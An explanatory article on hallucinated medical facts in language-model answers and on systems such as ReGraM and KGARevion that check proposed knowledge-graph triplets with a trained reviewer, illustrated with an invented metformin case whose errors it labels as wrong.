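# Reducing hallucinated medical facts in language-model answers by checking and revising each fact

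## What a hallucinated medical fact is, and what grounding an answer means

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. Patients and clinicians ask these models medical questions. Many of the answers are right, but some include, among correct statements, one that is false or that no evidence supports. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. One way to reduce hallucinations is to have a separate component accept or reject each statement in an answer. The model then rewrites the rejected statements before the reader sees the answer.

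An invented case shows what such a component has to find. A 68-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and weakening kidneys, and has never had heart disease. She asks whether she should stay on metformin, a common diabetes tablet, and whether she needs anything else. A model might produce this:

> Metformin lowers blood sugar mainly by reducing how much glucose the liver releases. You can keep taking it until your eGFR, the usual measure of kidney function, falls below 20. Because you have diabetes and are over 50, you should also take a low dose of aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. A 2021 trial by Harland and colleagues in the *European Journal of Renal Diabetology* showed that metformin protects the kidneys better when patients take it in the evening.

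The sentence about the liver is correct. The kidney threshold is false. Prescribing information in the United States and Europe sets the limit at 30, and a patient who followed the answer would keep taking the drug while it built up in her blood. The aspirin advice is outdated. American diabetes guidelines once included it, but since 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older. The citation is fabricated, because the trial by Harland and colleagues does not exist. The claim about evening doses is unsupported. It could be true, but the reader has no evidence for it.

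Each fault needs a different check. Anyone with the current prescribing information can catch the incorrect 20. A search of a journal catalogue exposes the made-up trial. The aspirin advice is harder to catch because it agrees with an old edition of a real guideline, and a checker using that edition will pass it. The evening-dose claim is even harder to catch because no document contradicts it.

The faults also differ in frequency. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of answers about European cardiology guidelines in which wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of the confirmed hallucinations and fabricated attributions 10.2%. A model can easily get a threshold wrong without inventing anything. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the example of HbA1c,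 a blood test for diabetes that American laboratories report as a percentage and British ones in millimoles per mole. A careless conversion between the two can invert a treatment threshold. They add that models deliver such errors in the same confident tone as correct content, so a busy clinician has few clues for spotting them.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, defined 13 types of medical error, planted one error at a time in otherwise unchanged answers, and had 12 clinical reviewers judge 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of the reviews, the planted error would have changed the diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could do this. They agreed less about fabricated evidence, which affects a reader's trust in the advice more than the advice itself.

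### Definitions, and three properties that come apart

Published definitions of hallucination differ, which affects whether the evening-dose claim in the metformin answer counts as one. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for clinical tasks, defines hallucination narrowly as plausible but factually incorrect information. Under that definition, the evening-dose claim doesn't count if it is true. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) also counts output that is logically inconsistent or that authoritative clinical evidence does not support, provided the fault could alter a clinical decision.

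*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a statement supported by neither the documents in the model's context nor the knowledge it learned in training. It treats faulty reasoning and outdated training data as separate failures. By this definition, the aspirin advice is not a hallucination, because the model learned it from genuine guidelines.

From here on, a hallucination means a plausible-sounding statement in a model's answer that is false or that the authoritative evidence does not support. This broad definition is the useful one for a system that checks facts one at a time, and it covers both the aspirin advice and the evening dose.

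Hallucinations also differ in how they relate to the sources. If the model has the current prescribing information in front of it and still writes 20, it has contradicted a source it was given, and a checker needs only that document to show the error. The evening-dose claim, in contrast, is not addressed by any source. To reject it, a checker has to search the literature and find nothing, which may only mean that the search was poor. Systems differ in how they handle statements that nobody can confirm or refute.

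A statement is grounded if it can be traced to a stated source that supports it, whether or not it is true. The aspirin advice would be grounded but still wrong if it linked to an old guideline. The sentence about the liver is true, but it isn't grounded as written because it cites no source.

Clinical appropriateness is a third property. "Metformin is a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes" is true and can be grounded in any textbook, but it is bad advice for a woman whose eGFR has fallen to 25. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing three things that automated fact-checking has to determine together: whether a medical fact is correct, whether it is clinically applicable, and whether it holds in the particular context. Most of the checks described in later sections determine whether a statement is grounded or whether a trained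 classifier judges it true, but usually not whether it suits the patient.

### Models, retrieval and knowledge graphs

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Training adjusted billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's continuations resembled the training text. The parameters contain no entry for metformin that an engineer could correct. Kim and colleagues trace hallucination to this training, which rewards likely text over accurate text and leaves the model overconfident. For example, both 20 and 30 read naturally after "until your eGFR falls below".

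In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match the question, then gives the model both the passages and the question. For the woman on metformin, a good passage would be the kidney section of the prescribing information, which includes the number 30. The model can then copy the number, and the system can show the reader where it came from. The model may still copy it incorrectly, or the search may return an old edition or a passage about a different drug.

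A knowledge graph stores facts in a stricter form. It is a database of links between named entities such as drugs, genes and diseases. Each link is a triplet, one fact written as head entity, relation, tail entity:

- (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes)
- (type 2 diabetes, can cause, chronic kidney disease)
- (metformin, contraindication, severe kidney disease)

A contraindication is a condition in which a patient should not receive a particular drug. Because triplets share entities, a program can follow them from the woman's diabetes to her kidneys, and then to the warning about metformin, even if she didn't mention a risk in her question.

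The schema is the fixed list of relations that a triplet may use. If the schema contains only "treats", "can cause" and "contraindication", no triplet can express the invented claim about evening doses. But the schema still allows false triplets such as (metformin, treats, asthma), and it excludes some useful facts. The contraindication triplet above, for example, cannot include the number 30 or the year of the guideline. A graph in this simple form cannot store the kind of fact that was most often wrong in the cardiology audit.

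To use a graph, a system must match the words of a question to the graph's entities, such as "weak kidneys" to the entry for chronic kidney disease. Models also hallucinate at this step. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) describes a test in which models had to attach codes from SNOMED, a large catalogue of numbered clinical concepts, to medical text. Working from memory, the best model (Claude Opus) produced nonexistent codes in 10.89% of cases and the worst (Claude Sonnet) in 19.34%. With retrieval, each produced only one nonexistent code. This measure is lenient, however, because a code can exist and still belong to the wrong disease.

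### How often models hallucinate without checks

No single rate exists. The figures depend on the questions, on the models, and above all on what the researchers count.

Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and four specialised for medicine on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the best, scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. MedGemma, a medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. The researchers also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients.

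The comparison may not show that medical training makes a model worse, which would be a surprising result. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar gap among small models. The general model Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 29.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and three medical models on 57.4% to 74.6%. But those medical models were built on base models older than Llama 3.1, so age may explain much of the difference. Changing the question set also affected the rate far more than changing the model did, since the same four models hallucinated on only 1.8% to 7.2% of a set of questions that other researchers had generated from research abstracts.

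Physicians who audited the remaining errors for Kim and colleagues found that 64% to 72% came from failures of causal or temporal reasoning, such as getting the order of events wrong, rather than from gaps in knowledge. Checking facts one at a time can miss these errors, because a model can draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. The checker can catch such an error only if the conclusion is among the statements it checks and a source covers it.

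*HalluHard* comes closer to how people use these systems. Fan and colleagues wrote open-ended questions from published clinical guidelines, had a second model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation, and told the model being tested to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model with web search then checked up to five claims from each response by finding and reading the cited documents. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or the document did not support it.

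On the medical guidelines, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode failed on 74.0% of claims and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 85.6%. With web search, the rates dropped to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 and 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures look much worse than those of Kim and colleagues, but the two sets measure different things. A true claim can fail in *HalluHard* if the model attached it to the wrong document. Fan and colleagues also designed the questions to be hard, and their judge is imperfect. On a sample of claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the content, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The test does show that citations in a model's answer, even with search switched on, often did not support the sentences they accompanied.

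The citation problem seems to have changed since Aljamaan (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, asked six chatbots for references on ten medical prompts and found that 169 of 500 titles were hallucinated. With search, newer models mostly cite documents that exist. On *HalluHard*'s questions about research papers, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited document still didn't support the content in 29.5% of its claims, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A checker that only confirms that a reference is real would miss most of these content failures. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response also reappeared later in the same conversation.

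Reports from June and September 2026 show that the problem continues. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.2, on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. None had a rate close to zero for the fabrications that matter most clinically. Most of these were wrong generic drug names, the only item that is never printed on the prescription and that the model must supply from memory. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), an Irish Times article, reported that a fifth of test answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic", a label that may cover more than hallucinations.

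The newest models probably hallucinate less than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, since Fan and colleagues found that more capable models within a family generally hallucinated less. It is hard to tell how much less from the usual health scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against lists of criteria written by physicians, and covers hallucinations in a separate section. Farrow and colleagues showed why a HealthBench score cannot stand in for a hallucination rate. They tested whether grading could distinguish between two answers that differed only by a planted error. HealthBench scored 0.599, where 0.5 means that the grading cannot tell the two apart and 1 means that it always prefers the original. Most often the two answers got the same score, and wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the criteria caught least well.

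### Propose, check, revise, answer

The systems that check each fact differ in most of their details, but they share a sequence of four steps.

1. **Propose.** The model produces candidate statements, for instance that patients can take metformin until their eGFR falls below 20.
2. **Check.** A verifier, meaning any component that judges whether a statement is correct or supported, accepts or rejects each one.
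3. **Revise.** The model rewrites a rejected statement, here perhaps changing 20 to 30, and the verifier checks it again. The number of rounds has a fixed limit.
4. **Answer.** The model writes the final answer from the statements that the verifier accepted. The rule that it may use no others is the gate.

Unverified generation, the baseline for judging all this, is the same or a comparable model answering without a verifier.

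The system depends on its verifier, which can pass a wrong statement (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection). Farrow and colleagues tested a simple version of the checking step on 380 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with a planted error, that HealthBench had scored the same. Their program split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. It extracted the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it found about three quarters of the errors that the benchmark had missed. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct, but a system that sent every flagged answer back for revision would spend much of its effort on text that may not have needed it.

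Existing designs check either triplets or written claims. KGARevion and ReGraM check triplets, and ReGraM lets the model propose missing ones only within a fixed set of entities and relations. Other systems check written claims by breaking each sentence of an answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable fact, and comparing these with guidelines or research papers. Triplets are short and have a fixed form, so developers can train a small classifier to judge them, but they leave out the dose, the patient group and the date. A written claim can include all of these, but its verifier has to find the right passage and interpret it.

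## Letting the model propose missing facts within fixed entities and relations

A knowledge graph rarely holds every fact that a question needs. KGARevion and ReGraM both use PrimeKG, which Chandak, Huang and Zitnik built by merging 20 sources (*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, 2023). PrimeKG has 129,375 entities and 4,050,249 links between them, but it includes only links recorded in at least one of those sources. When a link needed for a question is missing, ReGraM sometimes lets the language model suggest it in a form that a verifier can check, a step called hypothesis completion.

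The step starts from a region, the small set of triplets that the system has selected from the graph for one question. The model may propose a new triplet if both of its entities already appear in the region, its relation is in the schema, and the region does not already contain it. Suppose the region for the woman on metformin has two triplets:

- (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes)
- (type 2 diabetes, causes, chronic kidney disease)

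The model could propose (metformin, associated with, chronic kidney disease) but nothing about aspirin, because aspirin is not in the region. The proposal comes from the model's memory, so ReGraM uses it as evidence only if the reviewer, a classifier that judges single triplets, accepts it.

A triplet that the model proposes has no source, so it is not grounded even after the reviewer accepts it. Retrieval instead copies a triplet already in the graph, so any error in it comes from the graph.

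In free generation, the model can write any sentence, including one about an invented trial. *KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) constrains the model more than free generation does, but less than hypothesis completion. It asks the model for one to three triplets for each answer option. The model must choose from 18 relations but can name any entities. It writes its triplets before the system consults the graph, whereas ReGraM's model sees the region first and then fills the gaps.

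*Hypothesis-Conditioned Query Rewriting for Decision-Useful Retrieval* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothesis to guide the search for evidence. Its system answers multiple-choice questions using passages from medical textbooks. The model first guesses an answer and notes what evidence would confirm it. It then writes three search queries: one for evidence that supports the guess, one for evidence that separates it from the other options, and one to check clues in the question. Finally, the model picks an answer based on the retrieved passages, without seeing the guess. A wrong guess can misdirect the search, but the guess never becomes evidence, whereas an accepted triplet in ReGraM does.

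A wrong guess can still mislead the model. In a revised version of the paper, the guess was wrong for 2,560 of 9,448 question-model pairs, and the final answer repeated the wrong guess in 41.3% of those cases. On the same cases, a method that reworded the question into three queries, with no guess, was correct slightly more often (41.9% against 39.8%).

### How ReGraM builds the region

*ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model first assigns each question to one of five domains: genes and proteins, drugs and therapy, diseases and symptoms, pathways and metabolism, or "integrated" for questions that span several. The domain later determines which relations count most.

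The model then splits the question into at most three sub-questions. The prompt's example is "What drug that targets the FLT4 gene also suppresses inflammation?" This could be split into which drugs target FLT4, and then which of those suppress inflammation. On the hardest questions in one benchmark, going from one step to three raised short-answer accuracy from 14.8% to 20.8%. Accuracy was about the same with seven steps (21.0%) and lower with ten (18.0%).

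The system uses a program called scispaCy to match each sub-question to entities in the graph. scispaCy picks out medical terms and links them to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), in which the US National Library of Medicine combines about 190 medical vocabularies. A list of synonyms adds other names, so that "Tylenol" also matches acetaminophen, and fuzzy matching adds any entity whose spelling is at least 90% similar. The system then collects every PrimeKG triplet that includes one of these entities.

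There can be a great many. PrimeKG has about 63 links per entity on average, and drugs tend to have far more, because one source alone contributed over 2.6 million interactions between drugs. ReGraM keeps only 15 triplets. It picks them one at a time, each time taking the candidate with the highest score on this formula, a weighted version of a standard method called maximal marginal relevance:

> MMR(t) = λ × Sim(q, t) × w − (1 − λ) × max Sim(t, t′)

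The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the candidate triplet, written out as text.
- q is the sub-question.
- Sim is the similarity between two texts. A small language model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings.
- w is the weight of the candidate's relation in the question's domain, from 0.5 to 1.5.
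- t′ is a triplet that the system has already picked, and max takes the highest similarity between t and any of these. For the first pick there are none, so the second term is zero.
- λ is 0.7. It sets the balance between relevance, which the first term rewards, and repetition, which the second term penalises.

Suppose the sub-question is "What harm can metformin do?" The classifier's instructions assign questions about side effects to the drug domain, where "treats" has a weight of 1.5 and "causes" a weight of 0.7. This example uses invented similarities to illustrate the first pick. The triplet (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) has a similarity of 0.60 to the question and scores 0.7 × 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.63. The triplet (metformin, causes, lactic acidosis) names the drug's most dangerous side effect and has a higher similarity of 0.65, but it scores only 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.32.

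The first triplet ranks highest and is selected. In the second round, a near-copy such as (metformin, treats, diabetes mellitus) might have a similarity of 0.58 to the question and 0.95 to the selected triplet, giving it a score of 0.61 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32. If the lactic acidosis triplet has a similarity of 0.40 to the selected triplet, it now scores 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20 and again ranks too low, this time below a near-copy. If all the weights were 1, the lactic acidosis triplet would have come first.

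With 15 places, the useful triplet may still be included. But the example shows that the weights reflect an assumption about what drug questions are usually about, and that they can make the ranking worse for an unusual question. The published table of weights covers eight relations, such as "treats", "causes" and "regulates", but has no row for "contraindication", although PrimeKG has thousands of such links and the question about the woman on metformin requires one. It also has no row for "phenotype present", which appears throughout Lee and colleagues' worked examples. The table therefore cannot fully explain how the system ranks its triplets.

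Once the system has picked the triplets, it stays within that region of the graph and looks up nothing else for that sub-question.

### When the model may propose a triplet

ReGraM counts the triplets in the region and chooses one of three modes for each sub-question:

| Triplets in the region | Mode | What the model may use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | KG-STRICT | Only the region's triplets |
| 1 to 9 | HYBRID | The region's triplets and any proposed triplets that the reviewer accepts |
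| None | LLM-GUESS | Its own memory, with a warning that the answer rests on general knowledge |

The model proposes triplets only in HYBRID mode. It is instructed to rely on the known facts first and, if they are not enough, to offer "general, high-level plausible triplets" while avoiding new entities and overly specific relations. General statements are easier to get right but less likely to settle a clinical question.

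The system chooses a mode based on how many triplets the region has, not whether they help. A common drug or disease will almost always have more than ten links in PrimeKG. So if the system links the word "metformin" correctly, it will probably enter KG-STRICT mode, and the model will have to answer from the 15 selected triplets even if none of them mentions the kidneys. Hypothesis completion happens for entities with few links, which are not necessarily the ones with inadequate evidence.

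In text retrieval, finding many documents does not guarantee finding useful ones. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge sets of up to 15 documents that a plain search had found for medical exam questions. In 60.7% of cases, the set gave no strong support for the correct answer. Graph triplets may behave differently, but ReGraM's count does not rule out the same problem.

Lee and colleagues do not report how often each mode ran. Removing the reviewer, which works only in HYBRID mode, changed some scores by more than 20 percentage points, so that mode cannot have been rare.

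### What the closed-world rule excludes

Lee and colleagues require entities to come from the region and relations to come from the schema, and they call this restriction a closed-world assumption. In database theory, the term usually means that any fact missing from the database is assumed false. ReGraM does not make that assumption, since proposing missing facts would then be pointless. Its restriction limits which statements the model can make but does not determine which of them are true.

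HYBRID mode allows at most nine triplets, which name at most 18 different entities. Any of the 18 can be the head of a new triplet, and any of the other 17 can be its tail. With the eight relations in the weight table, the rule therefore permits up to 18 × 17 × 8 = 2,448 statements, including the nine already in the region. Across all the entities in PrimeKG, the same eight relations would permit about 134 billion.

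The rule therefore excludes nearly all possible statements, including any about an invented drug, a nonexistent trial or a disease unrelated to the question. But most of the 2,448 statements it allows are false, because any two entities give 16 possible statements, one for each relation in each direction, and usually at most a few are true.

With the two-triplet region for the woman on metformin, the model could propose this:

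- (metformin, treats, chronic kidney disease)

The triplet is well formed because both entities are in the region and "treats" is in the schema, but it is false, and dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The rule as stated would also permit the reverse, in which chronic kidney disease treats metformin. A stricter schema could require the head of "treats" to be a drug and its tail a disease. That would stop the reversed triplet, but only the reviewer can stop the original one.

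The number of permitted statements also falls as the evidence gets thinner, so hypothesis completion can add the least where the most is missing. A region with one triplet has two entities, so the model can choose from only 2 × 1 × 8 = 16 statements, one of which it already has.

A program can enforce the rule exactly by checking each part of a proposed triplet against the lists of allowed entities and relations. An instruction in a prompt is weaker because the model may ignore it. ReGraM includes the rule in its prompt, but its revision step partly serves to correct relations that violate the schema, which suggests that the model sometimes breaks the rule.

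### What happens when parts of the region builder are removed

Lee and colleagues tested the region builder by removing one part at a time. Without the domain prior, the system no longer adjusts relation weights to the question's domain. Without sub-questions, it handles the whole question in one step. Without re-ranking, it no longer uses the formula above to choose varied triplets.

Su and colleagues used four sets of questions. MedQA has questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, and MMLU-Med takes the medical subjects from a broad knowledge test. PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about research findings. MedDDx-Expert has questions whose answer options are very similar. Su and colleagues took these questions from STaRK-Prime, a question set built on PrimeKG itself. For short answers, the model was given no options, and GPT-4o compared its answer with the correct one. The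 table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Full system | No domain prior | No sub-questions | No re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | | | | |
| MedQA | 51.0 | 2.9 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| MMLU-Med | 65.5 | 5.3 | 31.9 | 42.3 |
| PubMedQA | 44.7 | 41.9 | 42.3 | not tested |
| MedDDx-Expert | 20.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| **Multiple choice** | | | | |
| MedQA | 54.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
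| MMLU-Med | 65.7 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| PubMedQA | 64.9 | 67.3 | 67.3 | not tested |
| MedDDx-Expert | 45.9 | 39.3 | 41.4 | 43.1 (full system in this test: 44.4) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the domain prior and the sub-questions are both essential. They argue that without the prior, irrelevant triplets fill the region and the model reasons from noise. Removing the prior lowers accuracy on short-answer MedQA from 51.0% to 2.9%, but raises it by two points on multiple-choice MedQA. Removing the sub-questions also slightly improves multiple-choice scores on every set except MedDDx-Expert, whose questions come from the same graph as the evidence.

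The test format explains some of this. A model given four options can ignore bad evidence and choose from memory, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Multiple-choice scores may therefore depend little on what a graph contains. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) retrained an older system called QA-GNN on MedQA with six versions of a UMLS graph. Its accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 38.7%, compared with 37.4% for an empty graph that held only meaningless placeholders. A second system lost only one to three points of accuracy with an empty graph.

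KGARevion, which builds no region, scored 36.5% on the same short-answer questions with the same judge, so the format does not explain why ReGraM scored only 2.9% without its domain prior. The underlying model can also answer many of the questions on its own. Su and colleagues found that plain Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1% on an open-ended version of MedQA, although their scoring was more lenient because it matched each response to one of the original options. The pipeline therefore stopped the model from giving answers it could otherwise have given.

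The collapse is harder to interpret because accuracy on short-answer MedQA was 12.2% with both the domain prior and the sub-questions removed, four times the score with only the prior removed. Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe the result of removing both as the most severe degradation. If each part simply improved the evidence, removing a second one should not help. Perhaps splitting the question lowers accuracy when the regions are bad, because the model then has to combine three misleading partial answers. A software fault, such as answers in a form that the judge could not read, would produce a similar pattern. The paper does not report the number of refusals and empty answers, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

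The large drops are better evidence that the pipeline is brittle than that regions help. They show that when a model is forced to answer from a small set of triplets, a poor choice of triplets can ruin its answers. The comparison with KGARevion is better evidence of whether regions help, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

These tests also provide little evidence about hypothesis completion. In the published algorithm, the system keeps up to 15 triplets, so a region with nine or fewer contains every candidate it found. In HYBRID mode, the weights and the re-ranking can therefore change the order of the triplets but not which ones are included. They affect which triplets are included only when there are more than 15 candidates, and the system is then in KG-STRICT mode, where the model proposes nothing.

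### How the constraints fail

The region depends on the entities identified in the question, and the linker often picks the wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues checked the links that scispaCy made for 40 answer options from ten MedQA questions. Of 122 links, 57 (46.7%) were correct, 23 were too general to be clinically useful, and 42 were wrong. Most options had at least one correct link, but the correct links were mixed with others that would bring in irrelevant triplets. The sample is small, and answer options are short phrases with little context. ReGraM links whole sub-questions, which may be easier.

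ReGraM's additions to the linker help with misspellings and brand names, but they can introduce errors. Hyperparathyroidism and hypoparathyroidism are opposite disorders, in which the body makes too much or too little of a hormone that controls calcium. By the usual measure of spelling similarity, their names are about 92% alike, which is enough to pass ReGraM's threshold of 90%. A question about one could therefore bring in triplets about the other. The closed-world rule would not catch this error, because it would treat the wrong disorder as a permitted entity. If the linker had missed the right disorder, the rule would also prevent the model from using it.

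Even perfect linking does not guarantee that the region contains the answer. A user who asks which drug targets FLT4 and suppresses inflammation names a gene and a process, but the answer is a drug. If no triplet in the region mentions that drug, the model cannot propose it, even if it could name the drug without this restriction. The same applies when a patient describes symptoms and wants a diagnosis, or when the woman on metformin asks what she could take instead. Hypothesis completion can only add links between entities that the system has already found. Free generation could supply the missing entity, but it could also invent one.

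Some facts do not fit in a triplet, which has no place for a dose, an age limit, the time since an operation or a kidney threshold like metformin's. A developer could create an entity called "eGFR below 30", but would then need a separate one for every threshold that matters. Chandak and colleagues dealt with such details by attaching written descriptions of drugs and diseases to PrimeKG's entities. ReGraM reasons over the links between entities, so it does not use this text as evidence.

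Outdated facts cause a similar problem. Chandak and colleagues collected most of their sources in May and June 2021, before the aspirin advice changed in 2022. They published instructions for updating the graph, but nothing in a triplet shows the model or the reviewer that it is out of date.

In the last type of failure, the earlier steps all succeed but the system still chooses the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues describe a question about a patient with symptoms of chronic cystitis (a long-lasting inflammation of the bladder), a reduced bladder capacity and frequent urination. The options were cystitis cystica, chronic cystitis, cystitis and interstitial cystitis, which was the correct answer. ReGraM split the question into three parts. Its region linked interstitial cystitis to abnormal bladder function, frequent urination, urination at night and inflammation of the bladder. The answers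 to the sub-questions also supported interstitial cystitis, and the third named it as the best match, but the system chose chronic cystitis.

The model may have chosen that option because the question mentions "chronic cystitis". The closed-world rule could not have prevented the error, because it applies to the triplets that the model proposes and not to the final answer, which the model writes in a separate step from the question and the collected evidence. In that step, the model is prompted to synthesise the evidence, but no component then checks whether the conclusion follows from it. Lee and colleagues suggest better ways of combining evidence and choosing between options. A simpler safeguard would be to compare the final choice with the answers to the sub-questions and send the question back when they disagree.

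## The classifier that accepts or rejects each proposed fact

If the model proposes (metformin, treats, chronic kidney disease), the classifier has to keep that triplet out of the answer. In both KGARevion and ReGraM, the classifier is a language model retrained for this one task.

The gate controls which evidence the answering model receives, but has less control over what the model writes. Although both teams prompt the model to base its answer on the accepted triplets, it can still add something from memory.

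### Three questions a verifier can answer

When a verifier accepts a statement, this can mean that the statement is true, that a particular document supports it, or that it resembles the facts in a knowledge graph. These can disagree, as three statements about the woman on metformin show:

| Statement | Evidence given to the verifier | True? | Supported by that evidence? | Resembles facts in the graph? |
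|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should start daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack | An old guideline that recommends it | No | Yes | Probably, because aspirin has many links to heart disease |
| Metformin treats chronic kidney disease | Metformin's current prescribing information | No | No | Possibly, because metformin treats a closely related disease |
| Finerenone treats chronic kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes | Metformin's current prescribing information | Yes | No | Perhaps not, because US regulators approved it in July 2021, after the makers of PrimeKG had collected most of their sources |

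No verifier can directly observe whether a statement is true. A verifier that reads guidelines judges whether they support the statement. The reviewers in KGARevion and ReGraM read no documents. They are instructed to judge whether a triplet is correct, but they are trained on examples based on a graph, so they mainly learn to judge whether a triplet resembles those in the graph.

The method comes from knowledge graph completion, the task of predicting which links are missing from a graph. *KG-BERT* (2019) describes the aim as assessing the plausibility of triplets that are not in the graph. It writes each triplet out as text and trains a language model to classify it. KGARevion adds information about the graph's structure to the text.

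The reviewer classifies each triplet without searching for it in the graph, although Su and colleagues write on their project page that KGARevion "verifies these triplets against a grounded knowledge graph", which sounds like a lookup. The reviewer can therefore reject a triplet that PrimeKG contains or accept one that it lacks. A lookup would be simpler, but it would reject every true fact that the graph lacks, including those that hypothesis completion is meant to supply.

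### How KGARevion trains its reviewer

Su and colleagues first turn the graph into numbers with a method called TransE. It gives each entity and each relation an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists until the head plus the relation comes close to the tail. The documentation of AmpliGraph, a software library for graph embeddings, gives the score as:

> score = −‖head + relation − tail‖

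The double bars stand for the length of what is left over, so a perfect fit scores 0 and worse fits score below 0. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but two invented numbers per item are enough to show the method. Let metformin be (1, 1), "treats" be (3, 1) and type 2 diabetes be (4, 2). Metformin plus "treats" equals type 2 diabetes, so the triplet scores 0. If asthma is at (9, 7), then (metformin, treats, asthma) scores −7.1. Chronic kidney disease shares many neighbours in the graph with type 2 diabetes, so it might lie nearby at (4, 3). The dangerous triplet (metformin, treats, chronic kidney disease) then scores −1, almost as good as the true one.

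Training pushes false triplets away from true ones. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity:

> loss = max(0, margin + score of the false triplet − score of the true triplet)

With a margin of 2, the asthma triplet gives a loss of 0, so it causes no change in training. The kidney triplet gives a loss of 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, so training adjusts the numbers to separate it from the true triplet, but only if the kidney triplet is among the false examples.

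Llama cannot use these numbers directly, because its own embeddings represent pieces of text. Su and colleagues therefore align the two. They had a language model write a description of each relation, with blanks for the two entities. The one for "indication" states that A is indicated for treating or managing a condition associated with B. Two equations then combine the description with the TransE embeddings:

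> V̂ = V + softmax(V Xᵀ) X
>
> Z = V̂ + norm(V̂) W₁ W₂

The symbols have these meanings:

- V has three rows, one each for the head, the relation and the tail. A trained layer has already converted each TransE embedding to the length that Llama uses.
- X has one row for each piece of text in the description.
- V Xᵀ compares every row of V with every row of X, and softmax turns each set of comparisons into weights that add up to 1.
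- norm rescales the numbers in each row to a standard range.
- W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers learned in training.
- Z is the result, again with three rows.

The first equation adds a weighted average of the description's words to each part of the triplet, with the most weight on the words that best match that part. The second equation passes the result through a small network and adds the network's output to that result.

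The alignment depends on good descriptions, and at least one is poor. "Contraindication" is described as a relation between two molecules, one of which causes harm or makes the other less effective. But in (metformin, contraindication, severe kidney disease), the tail is a disease, so the reviewer learns the relation that matters most to the woman on metformin from a description of something else.

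Su and colleagues then put the three rows of Z, which act like three extra words, in front of an explanation of what a triplet is and an instruction to answer "True" or "False". They train the model to produce the right word using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a typical size in Llama-3.1-8B, has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Su and colleagues chose, LoRA trains only 262,144 numbers for such a table, or 1.6% as many. Most of the information in the reviewer therefore still comes from the original Llama.

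To judge a new triplet, KGARevion matches its two entities to the graph through their UMLS codes and retrieves their embeddings. It gives the embeddings to the reviewer with the description and the instruction, and the reviewer outputs one word. If KGARevion cannot match one of the entities, it keeps the triplet without this check.

### ReGraM's reviewer

Lee and colleagues also train Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, at rank 64, but they replace TransE with RotatE. RotatE treats the numbers in an embedding as points on a plane and each relation as a rotation that should move the head onto the tail.

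Rotation suits relations that hold in both directions. If drug A interacts with drug B, then B interacts with A. In TransE, A plus the relation must equal B, and B plus the relation must equal A. This is possible only if the relation is zero and both drugs lie at the same point, which makes them indistinguishable. In RotatE, a half turn takes A to B and another takes B back to A. This matters for PrimeKG because a large share of its links are interactions between drugs.

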